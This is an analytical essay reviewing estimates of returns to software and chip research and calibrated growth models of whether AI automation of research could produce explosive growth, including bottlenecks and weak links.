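The highest software estimate in the survey is also among the least well supported. It is for SAT solvers, programs that look for true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The survey had no direct measurement of how quickly these programs improved. It relied on a study that found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that the software's performance doubled every two years, as that of chips did. Dividing that rate by the growth in the number of authors gives about 4.2, which the survey's statistical method lowers to 3.54. Because the rate comes from chips, it would be odd to treat either number as independent evidence that software research resembles chip research.

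The reinforcement learning figure measures data efficiency, meaning how many fewer trials a system needs to reach a given score. A system that needs fewer trials does not necessarily need less computing. The chess figure's output measure is close to what the software loop requires, since a more efficient engine does the same work with less computing. However, its research input is a count of tests, which are experiments that use computer time, so the 0.83 is closer to a return on experiments than a return on researchers.

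For the remaining domains, the input is the number of people who published papers on a topic. The survey counted people in image recognition only if their papers were about both computer vision and deep learning, the method based on many-layered neural networks that became dominant in the field after 2012. This narrow group started small and grew 64% a year. A broader group, such as everyone working on computer vision, probably grew more slowly. If it grew 30% a year, the same progress in efficiency would give an r of about 3.1 instead of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the choice of topic and that they had too little data to make it in a more principled way.

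Headcounts have another weakness that probably makes r look too low. When a field grows quickly, new researchers may be less productive than average, so real research input grows more slowly than headcount. Copies of an AI system do not get worse as their number grows, although they may still duplicate each other's work. A possible bias in the other direction is that people and money move into fields that look promising, so some of the apparent effect of research on progress may be the effect of expected progress on research. The survey looked for a way to separate the two effects in chess and did not find one.

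Forethought's figure for algorithms in general is the roughest in the table. A study of many classes of algorithm found a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets, and the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Close to half of the classes hardly improved, while around a quarter doubled in efficiency in under a year on average. If research input grew 7% a year for both groups, r would be about zero for the first and above 10 for the second. With such a wide spread, the median is weak evidence about AI research, and Forethought advises being especially cautious about the result.

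Language models matter most for the software loop, but data on them are limited. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training them doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. If the research workforce doubled every year, which is plausible for a leading company in recent years but not for the whole period, r would be about 1.5. The uncertainty in the doubling time alone would put r anywhere from 0.9 to 2.4.

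That is consistent with Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.8 for frontier laboratories. Their estimates also fell on both sides of 1, with very large uncertainty, and they argued that better measurement would have to come from experiments because historical data on research input and output are so imperfect. Ho also co-wrote the 2024 survey, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Software progress while computing power grew

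The most serious problem with all the AI software estimates is that researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more and larger experiments. If the extra computing power caused much of the progress, dividing software growth by growth in the number of researchers overstates how much the added researchers contributed.

*I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a comment on an online forum, estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year and hardware grows fourfold. It puts growth in research labour at 1.6-fold after a deduction for parallel work, which implies that the workforce itself roughly doubles. In doublings per year, these rates are about 1.8 for software (taking the middle of the range), one for labour before the deduction and two for hardware.

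Let a be the number of software doublings that one doubling of labour brings, and c the number that one doubling of computing brings. The yearly figures then give a + 2c = 1.8. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, and the data are not enough to identify the right one. The table lists four pairs and, for each, the strength of a fully automated software loop when physical computing is held fixed.

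| Return to computing (c) | Return to labour (a) | Loop strength if experiments stay as expensive | Loop strength if experiments get cheaper as software improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Much of the disagreement is over the last column, which depends on how much computing experiments save when software improves. Any saving lets a fixed stock of chips run more experiments each year. If the savings are complete, the loop's strength is a + c, which is at or above 1 for most ways of dividing the credit. If researchers can learn only from experiments near the size of the largest models, there are no savings and the strength is a. Forethought leans towards large savings, partly because OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.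 It also expects a large AI workforce to design better experiments, catch errors before the experiments run and stop unpromising runs early.

Growing computing power may also have helped by letting researchers look for methods that work only at larger scales, where the easy ideas had not yet been found. With fixed hardware, that supply of new problems would end. Measurements of image recognition give a rough idea of how much this might matter. Researchers at OpenAI measured the computing needed to train a system to one fixed level of performance, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The survey's r of 1.44 is based on a doubling time of nine months, and that estimate allows performance to rise. Replacing nine months with 16, and leaving the growth of research input unchanged, lowers r to about 0.8, which is below the threshold. The two measurements cover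 different years and use different methods, so the difference may have other causes.

Forethought reaches its own range by making several such corrections, upwards and downwards. It starts from the estimates for image recognition and the other fields. It then allows for other gains that multiply with those from better training methods. These include fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), software built around the model and faster running of the model, and they might raise r by up to a factor of two. Systems also gain new abilities that a measure of efficiency misses, and Forethought thinks these could plausibly double r again, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. Holding hardware constant halves this to 0.5 to 2. The two increases and the final cut are judgements, and they are as large as the differences between most of the measured values.

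Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 is in the middle of that lower range in proportional terms. Their own range is 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three in each direction. They describe their simulation as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. On this evidence, r_S for AI research with fixed hardware is probably within a factor of two or three of 1, but the historical data do not establish whether it is above or below 1.

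### Returns to chip research

Chip research has a much longer and steadier record. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping the density of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times while research input doubled only about four times, so r is about 5. They estimated β in the growth equation at 0.2, assuming λ is 1. The 18-fold increase shows that ideas are getting harder to find, but chips improved so quickly that the returns still look very high next to those in other fields. For productivity in the whole US economy, the same paper's estimates imply an r of about 0.32.

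Davidson's estimates use the cost of computing, which is closer to hardware quality as defined here than transistor density is. He found an r of about 7 over the long run and about 5 from 2006 to 2022 for graphics chips, the kind used to train and run AI systems. At r = 5, each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research cut the cost of computing by a factor of 32. Forethought warns that both estimates of r may be somewhat too high.

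There appears to be no published estimate of r_H below 1, and only an extreme error in the data could produce one. For r_H to have been 1 from 1971 to 2014, research input would have had to double every two years along with density, growing about three-million-fold instead of the measured 18-fold. Guzey and colleagues (2021) criticised Bloom and colleagues' choice of input, and argued that reasonable alternatives change the results for chips in particular. Those changes could alter r_H substantially without bringing it near the threshold.

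A more worrying possibility is that research spending did not cause most of the progress. Erdil and colleagues tested whether the measure of research that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole US economy had any detectable effect on productivity. They could not reject the hypothesis of no effect (p = 0.13), and they think a similar criticism applies to the other cases in the paper. Chip manufacturers also learn by making chips, and the cost of transistors has fallen smoothly with cumulative production over several decades. Since production and research spending rose together, their effects cannot be separated in the data. If production experience were responsible for half the gain, r_H for research alone would be about 2.5. Discoveries in neighbouring fields, such as optics and materials science, pose the same problem.

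The method may also introduce error. Davidson divided growth rates, an approach that overestimated the returns in chess about threefold, and Bloom and colleagues did something similar. Correcting a threefold overestimate would lower an r_H of 5 to about 1.7. The error is probably smaller for chips, because dividing growth rates works best when growth is steady, and both density and research input grew at fairly steady rates for decades.

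If r_H is anywhere near these values, the hardware loop falls below the threshold only while people, or physical inputs that AI labour cannot supply, account for most of the work of chip research. That could remain the case indefinitely if the physical work is never automated. With r_H = 5, the loop is above the threshold by itself once the automated share f_H exceeds 0.2, and with r_H = 7 once it exceeds about 0.14. The software loop, by contrast, may be weak because its returns are low.

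### From a historical 5 to a forecast of 4

Researchers at Forethought adjust the estimate of 5 for a future in which AI does the thinking in chip research. They multiply it by 0.6, because only about 60% of the inputs are cognitive, which gives 3. They double that to 6, because more computing also lets companies train better models. Then they reduce it to 4, because returns should fall as chips approach physical limits.

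The reduction to 3 is sound in principle, because part of chip research spending goes to equipment, materials and test production, which a larger AI workforce does not by itself supply. If research input is a product of powers, as in the joint condition, and companies divide their budgets efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. A 1% rise in cognitive labour then raises total research input by 0.6%. In the joint condition, however, 0.6 is a ceiling on f_H, and r_H stays at 5. Starting from 3 and also lowering f_H to account for equipment would count the same constraint twice. Cognitive labour's share may also change. If physical experiments are hard to replace, they would matter more as cognitive labour became abundant, and 0.6 would be too high.

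The doubling to 6 reflects what a company can do with better chips, not how productive chip research is. With twice the computing, a company can run twice as many copies of its AI system. It can also train the next system with twice as much computing, which makes each copy more capable. Forethought treats this second benefit as equal to another doubling of the workforce. The benefit is real, and the definition of AI labour used so far leaves it out, in line with Ord's objection that the simple model ignores intelligence. But treating it as equal to a full doubling is a guess, and the benefit arrives only after the company has trained the new system.

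The reduction to 4 is the least precise. Returns to chip research must fall at some point, and Davidson's estimate is lower for recent graphics chips than for the long run. This might be an early sign of that fall, although the recent figure comes from a different set of products. Forethought's own estimate that chips could still improve by about six orders of magnitude suggests that the limits are not close. A cut of one third is reasonable, but no measurement supports it over a cut of one tenth or one half.

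The doubling is the most doubtful step, but estimated hardware returns stay above 1 without it, at 5 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 2. For them to fall below 1, cognitive work would have to make up less than 30% of the inputs to chip research, half the share Forethought assumes.

### Whether the two numbers can be added

The joint condition adds f_S r_S to f_H r_H, which only makes sense if both terms measure the same thing, namely how much each technology can raise the growth of AI labour in response to 1% growth in AI labour. The published estimates of r are not in that form, and converting them requires care with both research input and results.

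Software research input is usually measured in people, and chip research input in money. The two estimates can still be used together if each r is paired with an f that refers to the same kind of input. If chip research input includes equipment, f_H has to reflect that AI labour can't replace the equipment. If software input is only a headcount, f_S can reach 1, but r_S then includes the unmeasured contribution of experiments. Spending also has to be corrected for wage growth. Suppose chip research spending grows 10% a year, wages 4% and chip quality 30%. Dividing quality growth by spending growth gives an r of 3, while dividing it by the 6% growth in the number of researchers the money could hire gives 5. Bloom and colleagues made this correction. Without it, a chip estimate is too low relative to a software estimate based on headcounts.

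Results also need a common unit, because r depends on the scale used to measure the technology. To measure progress in chess, Erdil and colleagues converted the program's rating into computing saved, counting roughly 100 rating points as one doubling. If 50 points counted as a doubling, the same history would show twice as many doublings and r would be 1.65 instead of 0.83. The threshold of 1 therefore has meaning only if a doubling of the technology doubles the AI workforce. Computing per dollar meets this condition directly when spending is constant. Transistor density meets it only to the extent that denser chips also provide proportionally more computing per dollar. Training efficiency in image recognition is a looser proxy, because training a system with less computing does not by itself let a company run more copies. The difference seems minor in that field, because the computing needed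 to run a system halved every 15 months and the computing needed to train one halved every 16 months.

Double counting is most likely with the gain from larger training runs. If the estimate for chips is raised because they allow companies to train more capable models, the estimate for software should be raised too, since a more efficient training method has the same effect as more computing. Forethought's software range already includes an allowance for new abilities, so its adjusted figures for the two loops are at least roughly in the same unit. Combining the survey's 1.44 for software with Forethought's 4 for chips mixes two definitions of AI labour and overstates the hardware loop relative to the software loop. Models that include a separate link from training computing to capability, like the one by Cunningham and colleagues, should use the unadjusted value for chips, since the link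 already accounts for the benefit.

The correction for fixed hardware creates a problem in the other direction. Lowering r_S from a range of 1 to 4 to one of 0.5 to 2 is right for a software loop that runs alone. When the hardware loop is also running, the chips do improve, and they supply some of the extra experiments that the correction took away. Take the case from the table in which labour and computing each have a return of 0.6 and experiments stay as expensive. Software growth on a steady path is then 0.6 times the growth of AI labour plus 0.6 times the growth of hardware. The same algebra that produced the joint condition now gives a threshold with an additional term:

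a + f_H r_H + c × f_H r_H = 1

With f_H r_H = 0.3, the simple sum is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, below the threshold. The additional term, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, raises the total to 1.08, above it. Adding a software estimate for fixed hardware to a hardware estimate can thus miss a joint explosion that the same evidence supports. Using the higher software range for growing hardware can instead predict an explosion that the evidence doesn't support, because it assumes that AI labour will do what larger experiments did in the past.

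## Calibrated growth models: what the two estimates give together

The historical data put r_S somewhere near 1 and r_H well above it. Davidson and colleagues (National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35155, 2026) used similar values, an r_S of about 1 and an r_H of 5, to work out how much research AI has to automate before growth becomes explosive. For general research, meaning research outside software and chips, they used an r of 0.32, the value that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the whole US economy. They put the share of wages in production costs at 0.6.

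### How much automation the calibration requires

With these values, the condition for explosive growth becomes:

f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A + f_Y > 1

Here f_A is the automated share of tasks in general research, and f_Y is the automated share in producing goods and services. The weight of 0.53 is 0.32 divided by the wage share of 0.6. Each row of the table assumes that AI automates the same share of tasks in every listed sector and none elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues report the first four thresholds, and the last two follow from their condition by simple arithmetic.

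| Sectors with automation | Sum of the weights | Automated share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | about 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| All sectors | 7.53 | 13% |
| All sectors except software research | 6.53 | 15% |
| All sectors except chip research | 2.53 | 39% |

Chip research has the largest effect on the result. Leaving out software research raises the threshold for the whole economy only from 13% to 15%, while leaving out chip research triples it. In their column, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much for explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. The weights above give a ratio of five for that comparison and about nine for chip research against general research, so the column's figure seems to describe the second comparison.

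The 20% threshold is better read as a share of research spending than as the fraction of chip engineers that AI must replace. In the model, the share of tasks that AI does always equals its share of research spending, but in practice the two can differ. A company might have AI do half the steps in designing a chip and spend only 2% of its research budget on it, because those steps had become very cheap. The spending share would then be the better guide to f_H, and the company would be far below the threshold.

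As a rough historical check, better chips powered better design tools without causing explosive growth, which fits the calibration only if the weight of computers in chip research stayed well below 20%. If that weight was 5%, part of the measured progress came from cheaper computing rather than more researchers. Correcting for this lowers r_H from about 5 to about 4 and raises the threshold for chip research alone to 25%.

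Automation can raise growth substantially before the economy reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles the long-run growth rate of output. In the steady-path algebra, doubling takes about 7%. By the same algebra, long-run growth is 1.5 times its original rate at 5% automation, 3.7 times at 10% and 9 times at 12%. The economy approaches these rates over time, so growth would not reach nine times its original rate the year after automation reached 12%.

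### Where the joint condition makes a difference

In this calibration, two loops that each fall short of the threshold can still cross it together, but only while AI does part of the research. If AI did all of the research, the hardware loop would have a strength of 5 and would cross the threshold without the software loop.

Neither loop crosses the threshold alone when f_S, the automated share of software research, is less than 1 and f_H, the automated share of chip research, is less than 0.2. Together they cross it when f_H is greater than (1 − f_S)/5. If AI has automated half of software research, the loops can therefore cross the threshold together, but not separately, when the automated share of chip research is between 10% and 20%. If AI has automated 80% of software research, the range is 4% to 20%. Above 20%, the hardware loop crosses the threshold alone.

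How long the system stays in that range depends on the order of automation. If AI automates software research first, as Forethought expects, even slight automation of chip research could start the joint explosion. If automation of chip research then quickly passes 20%, the joint condition only makes the explosion start earlier. The joint condition would matter permanently if physical experiments and tacit skills kept f_H at, for example, 0.15.

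The calibration uses one pair of returns, but the evidence is consistent with many others. The next table shows how much of chip research must be automated for the two loops to reach the threshold, leaving out general research and the wider economy. These shares are calculated from the joint condition and are not a published result.

| Automated share of software research | r_S | r_H = 0.5 | r_H = 1 | r_H = 3 | r_H = 5 |
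|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| 100% | 1.2 | none needed | none needed | none needed | none needed |
| 50% | 0.5 | not possible | 75% | 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.8 | not possible | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 80% | 40% | 13% | 8% |

Uncertainty about r_S matters much less when r_H is high. If software research is fully automated and r_H = 5, the share of chip research that AI must supply rises from 4% to 10% when r_S falls from 0.8 to 0.5. At r_H = 0.5, the same fall in r_S raises the share from 40% to 100%, which is more than AI could supply if cognitive work is only 60% of the inputs. If r_H is about 2, the value left after correcting for physical inputs and approaching limits, the required share is 25% at r_S = 0.5.

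The table also shows that an r_S above 1 doesn't guarantee that the software loop accelerates by itself. With r_S = 1.2, it does so only once AI has automated 83% of software research. At 50%, it also needs gains from chip research, and automating 8% to 13% of that research is enough if r_H is between 3 and 5.

### Simulated dates

Davidson and colleagues also simulated how quickly growth would explode. They started software at 110% growth a year and chips at 37%, which are roughly the recent trends. With continuous compounding, these rates mean a tripling of software and a gain of about 45% in chips each year. If AI then does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, the model reaches infinity in about six years. If AI does 80% of software research and still 5% of tasks elsewhere, it takes about 16 years.

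| Contribution to the sum | All software research automated | 80% of software research automated |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Chip research, 5% automated | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Production of goods and services, 5% automated | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| General research, 5% automated | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Total without chip research | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| Time until the model reaches infinity | about 6 years | about 16 years |

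In the faster scenario, software alone reaches the threshold, and the rest of the economy adds 0.33, of which chip research supplies 0.25. With 80% of software research automated, the system would be below the threshold without the hardware loop. Both scenarios therefore depend heavily on the assumption that r_H is 5. If it were 2, chip research would add only 0.10, and the totals would be 1.18 in the faster scenario and 0.98 in the other.

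Automated chip research accounts for less than half of the early acceleration in the six-year scenario. At r_S = 1, a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips grows at a constant 110% a year. It speeds up when something else adds to AI labour, and in the first years that is mainly the 37% annual improvement in chips, most of which people produce.

In a rough calculation with the same starting rates, no loss from parallel work and 3% annual growth in chip spending, the model reaches infinity in a little over six years, close to the published date. After four years, software is growing roughly 750% a year. If AI does no research on chips and no work in the rest of the economy, but people keep improving chips at 37% a year, software is still growing about 540% a year after four years. In that second case the model never reaches infinity at a finite date, but an observer would have trouble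 telling the two paths apart until the fifth year. Ordinary progress in chips could therefore matter more to a software loop near the threshold than the first few per cent of automation in chip research.

Davidson and colleagues also ran the model with 15% and 20% automation. The two resulting dates are reversed between their text and the graph's caption. The caption is right, since 20% automation must lead to the explosion sooner than 15%.

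The starting rates may be too low for full automation, because they extrapolate from research done mostly by people and leave out the initial jump in speed that Forethought expects from a very large AI workforce. Such a jump would bring the date forward if r_S = 1, since the loop would not lose speed, but a lower r_S would erode the jump over time.

Ord's objection to models without delays removes the six-year singularity but not the acceleration before it. He thinks the default for AI research is growth that outpaces any exponential but does not become infinite in finite time.

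### How close the software loop is today

The thresholds above say how much automation would be enough, but not how much exists. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for the software loop. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and multiplied three numbers:

- The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of training has roughly tripled each year and research effort (people and computing for experiments) has grown about as fast.
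- Each 1% gain in training efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. A tripling therefore adds about seven points.
- Each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by about 9% since companies launched coding agents, judging from what engineers report about their own gains.

The software loop accelerates by itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%, because 0.15 × 6.5 × 1 is about 1, the threshold for self-acceleration. At 9% the product is about 0.59. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not currently accelerating by itself, but they find that the effect of each point has been increasing.

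Their estimate covers no chip research, so it can't show whether the two loops together are above the threshold. As a rough approximation, we can treat 0.59 as f_S r_S in the joint condition. Chips would then have to contribute another 0.41, which requires automating 8% of chip research if r_H = 5 and 21% if r_H = 2. On these figures, the two loops together could cross the threshold well before the software loop does so alone.

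The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. Replacing the threefold annual rate with an estimate of 2.5-fold for training at the largest scale raises the required effect to about 18%. Using a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements combined lowers it to about 7%, which the observed 9% would already exceed. Both results assume that nothing else in the calculation changes, which is doubtful for the tenfold estimate because it includes more kinds of progress than the training efficiency behind the figure of 0.065 points.

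Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to reach the 9%, which starts from spending. The effect of capability on research should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, times the value of a more capable system relative to more copies of the old one. Older measurements put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3 on the scale of the index. To produce an effect of 9%, companies would have to spend between 30% and 60% of their research budgets on running AI. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think companies probably still spend little on running AI compared with staff and experiments. If so, engineers may be overstating their gains, the older measurements may be out of date, or companies may be spending less on AI labour than it is worth.

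The same measurements can be used to check Forethought's guess that doubling training compute lets a company train a system capable enough to be worth another doubling of the workforce. The relative value of 0.15 to 0.3 implies that doubling training compute is worth one to two doublings of the workforce, so the guess is at the lower end of that range.

Davidson and colleagues' thresholds are based on only one doubling of AI labour for each doubling of software or chip quality. Counting two or three doublings would lower the threshold for software research alone from about 100% to between 33% and 50%, and the threshold for both kinds of research from 17% to between 6% and 8%. This would be the largest correction in the calibration, but it rests on a trade-off measured in 2023 that held only over a limited range.

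### GATE: investment, frictions and ceilings

The joint condition assumes that spending and research shares follow fixed rules. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, lets them adjust. An imaginary planner looks ahead and divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research to make people as well off as possible over time. If investment in AI starts to yield returns, the planner can put a larger share of output into it, which the fixed-share model rules out.

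GATE's growth equations for software and chips have the same form as the one used here, but they measure research input in money. For chips, GATE starts from Davidson's earlier estimate that r_H is about 5.2, so it adds no independent evidence on the returns to chip research. It then assumes that 1% more spending yields only 0.35% more research labour, which gives a return of about 1.8 per doubling of spending, compared with 5.2 per doubling of labour.

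GATE measures research input in money, which weakens the research loops. If AI systems do the research, a dollar buys more research labour every year as software and chips improve, but in GATE a given budget has the same direct effect whether AI labour is cheap or expensive. Better AI speeds up chip research only by making the economy richer or by making the planner willing to invest more. The developers note that users can change the exponents to represent more automated research, but this is an indirect substitute for f_S and f_H. GATE is therefore more informative about the economic loop than about the joint research loop.

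GATE models the delay between a better chip and more computing more realistically. Better software improves every chip already installed, but a better chip design helps only when companies buy new chips. GATE assumes that 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If companies only replaced those chips, a new design would take 2.3 years to make up half of the stock. With the stock doubling every seven months, as it has since 2022, a new design takes less than six months. The delay doesn't change the threshold, but it makes the hardware loop slower when spending is flat.

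In GATE, the cost of adding computing capacity also rises more than quadratically with the rate of expansion, to reflect scarce equipment and the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory. This matters little while computing grows at a constant rate, because the extra cost stays a constant fraction of spending. In an explosion, the growth rate keeps rising, and so does that fraction. Software avoids this cost, so the economic loop would weaken first.

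The most important difference in GATE is that it limits how much each technology can improve. By default, chips can become 100,000 times better than at the start of 2025 and software 10,000 times better. Growth slows in proportion to the distance covered toward the limit, measured in factors of ten, so a technology halfway there improves half as fast as it otherwise would.

Such a ceiling lowers the returns to research from the start, even though it is far away. Each improvement makes the next one harder because ideas become scarcer and the ceiling comes closer. Under GATE's default values, an underlying r_H of 5.2 gives an effective r_H of about 2.4 at the start and 1.6 halfway to the ceiling. With GATE's main value of λ for research labour, 0.4, an underlying r_S of 1 gives an effective r_S of about 0.79 at the start.

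With these lower values, the sum in the six-year scenario of Davidson and colleagues falls from 1.33 to about 0.99, just below the threshold. With no loss from parallel work (λ = 1), it would be about 1.15. These results are calculated from GATE's equations, not by running the model, and they depend on the shape of the ceiling. GATE uses a simple formula for the ceiling, chosen without data on how progress slows near a limit. If returns stayed constant until the last factor of ten, the calibration would hold for most of the way. Burtsev reaches the same general conclusion, that rising difficulty can end a period in which AI research amplifies itself.

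GATE should not count as evidence against an explosion, because its developers excluded one on purpose. They left out AI's effect on research outside software and chips, explaining that including it would produce explosive growth for many parameter values. Their method can't handle such growth, because it compares lifetimes of consumption and needs the total to be finite. They acknowledge that the omission may make their economic forecasts too conservative. Other simplifications, including the absence of any limit on training data, push towards forecasts that are too fast.

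### Limits that Davidson and colleagues acknowledge

Davidson and colleagues present their result as a claim about what is possible, and they call the six-year simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also caution that an explosion may take many decades near the threshold. This caveat matters most for the 13% and 17% figures, which mark the start of acceleration, and less for the six-year scenario, where the sum is 1.33 and software is already tripling every year.

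They also name physical limits on building computing capacity. This objection is strong against the economic loop, which needs factories and power plants, but weaker against software and chip research, which improve what a given amount of spending can do. In the six-year scenario, production and general research add only 0.08 to the sum, and removing them leaves 1.25.

The published scenarios also assume that AI automates a fixed share of tasks at the start and never automates more. Real automation would be gradual, which would delay the explosion, and would probably not stop at 5% of chip research, which would bring it closer. A simulation with fixed shares can't show which effect is larger.

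Davidson and colleagues end their column more confidently, writing that the labour share, the returns to research and the automated share are all observable. That is true of the labour share, but the published ranges for the returns to software research still extend well below and above 1. The automated share is the least observable because it depends on how AI companies divide their research budgets.

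The most serious caveat is that the model assumes there are no bottlenecks. If the automated share of chip research stays at 5%, a 1,000-fold increase in AI labour raises research input by 41% in the model, and a million-fold increase doubles it. If people remain essential for some steps, the doubling could be a large overestimate. Davidson and colleagues find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the drag from such bottlenecks.

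## Models with bottlenecks, limited parallel work and delays

The simple joint condition, f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1, assumes that no other input limits what AI labour can do. Research also needs people for some tasks, computing for experiments, laboratories, and time for each step to finish. A shortage of any of these can prevent the joint explosion or delay it, depending mostly on whether the scarce input grows with AI labour.

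### When people remain essential for some tasks

In Davidson and colleagues' calibration, automating 17% of software and chip research is enough for explosive growth. That figure depends on an elasticity of substitution of one between AI and human work. If the elasticity is below one, research tasks are complements, and extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of work on another.

The standard task model shows how this changes the automated share. Suppose AI does a fraction q of the tasks in a field and people do the rest. Let A and L be the amounts of AI and human labour, in units that do equal work on a task, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Once AI labour is plentiful enough to handle all of its tasks, its weight f follows from:

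f/(1−f) = (q/(1−q))^(1/σ) × (L/A)^((1−σ)/σ)

At σ = 1 the last factor equals 1, so f equals q regardless of the amount of AI labour. When σ is below 1, f falls as AI labour grows. The table shows this for σ = 0.5 when AI does 80% of the tasks in both fields, with r_S = 1 and r_H = 5.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | Weight of AI (f) | Research input (people alone = 1) | Joint sum (J) | Share of tasks AI must do to keep f at 0.8 |
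|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 5 | 4.8 | 80% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 89% |
| 80 | 0.17 | 20.8 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 24.6 | 0.1 | 98% |

This system starts almost five times above the threshold and drops below it once AI labour has grown 20-fold. Research input can never exceed 25 times what people achieve alone, because people must still do a fifth of the tasks. Higher returns only postpone the drop, because with q fixed, J goes to zero as f does for any finite values of r_S and r_H.

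Adding the hardware loop does little against this kind of bottleneck. Better chips and better software both supply more AI labour, which is already in surplus. Both loops are also multiplied by f, so both weaken as f shrinks. Two weak loops are the most vulnerable to it. With r_S = 0.7, r_H = 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated in both fields, J starts at 1.08 and falls below 1 once AI labour has grown by only 80%.

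The reply to this objection is that q will not stay fixed. If the number of human researchers is constant, f holds steady only when the ratio of automated to human tasks grows at 1 − σ times the growth rate of AI labour. A hundredfold increase in AI labour then requires a tenfold increase in that ratio at σ = 0.5, and a 25-fold increase at σ = 0.3. AI never has to automate every task, as long as the share left to humans keeps shrinking fast enough. In an explosion, however, AI labour grows ever faster, so that share would have to approach zero within the same finite time. The result of Davidson and colleagues holds under bottlenecks only if this condition is met.

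*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the number of AI researchers, which grows with effective compute, from their capability, which determines how many tasks they can do. Growth slows if either falls behind. If capability lags, the tasks that only humans can do limit progress. Without gains in efficiency, the number of AI researchers stays fixed even if AI systems become more capable, and a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth when ideas keep getting harder to find. The hardware loop increases the number of AI researchers, but it improves their capability only as far as better chips allow larger training runs and those runs teach AI systems to do new tasks.

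Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect of capability on research is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They propose treating automation as a choice that laboratories make as their systems improve, instead of a fixed share. Nobody seems to have estimated how quickly the part of AI research left to humans shrinks as AI labour grows, though that estimate would settle the question.

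### Weak links in the wider economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists, makes the most developed case for a low elasticity. They call essential tasks weak links. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would still be no larger than the output of that task.

They set σ at 0.3. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that these are upper bounds on σ, because firms can also respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks. They also note that computing became vastly cheaper and more abundant after 2000, yet the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. With an elasticity of one and a fixed set of tasks, that share would have stayed constant. The formula above predicts such a fall in f when σ is below one.

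Their historical accounting supports the same conclusion. If the US business sector had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, it would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. One weakness of this result is that they measured automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, which tasks machines had taken over in each year. They themselves call the measurement heroic.

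They then simulate the future with automation in both production and research. Growth accelerates in every version, because automation yields ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. In both cases growth accelerates slowly for decades and explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

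This result differs sharply from the 13% that Davidson and colleagues calculate for the whole economy. Much of the gap comes from the elasticity, which is 1 in their baseline and 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's. The evidence favours a value below one for the economy as a whole, but it is less informative about AI research, which is a much narrower activity. Software research may have no tasks that people must do, whereas chip research involves physical work and looks more like the rest of the economy.

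Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to think that even software research has weak links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, he writes, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Until recently people made those decisions for every computer, and AI research agents would have to take them over. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts much of his framework but disputes the timing. It notes that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, and predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier. They disagree about how quickly q approaches 1, and historical rates of automation may be a poor guide to that.

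### Experiments, laboratories and factories

Even if AI systems did all the thinking, they would still need computing for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates whether research labour can replace that computing. In its baseline specification the two are substitutes, so a growing AI workforce could keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. In a second specification, which accounts for the scale of the most advanced models, they are complements, and there is not enough data to tell which specification is right.

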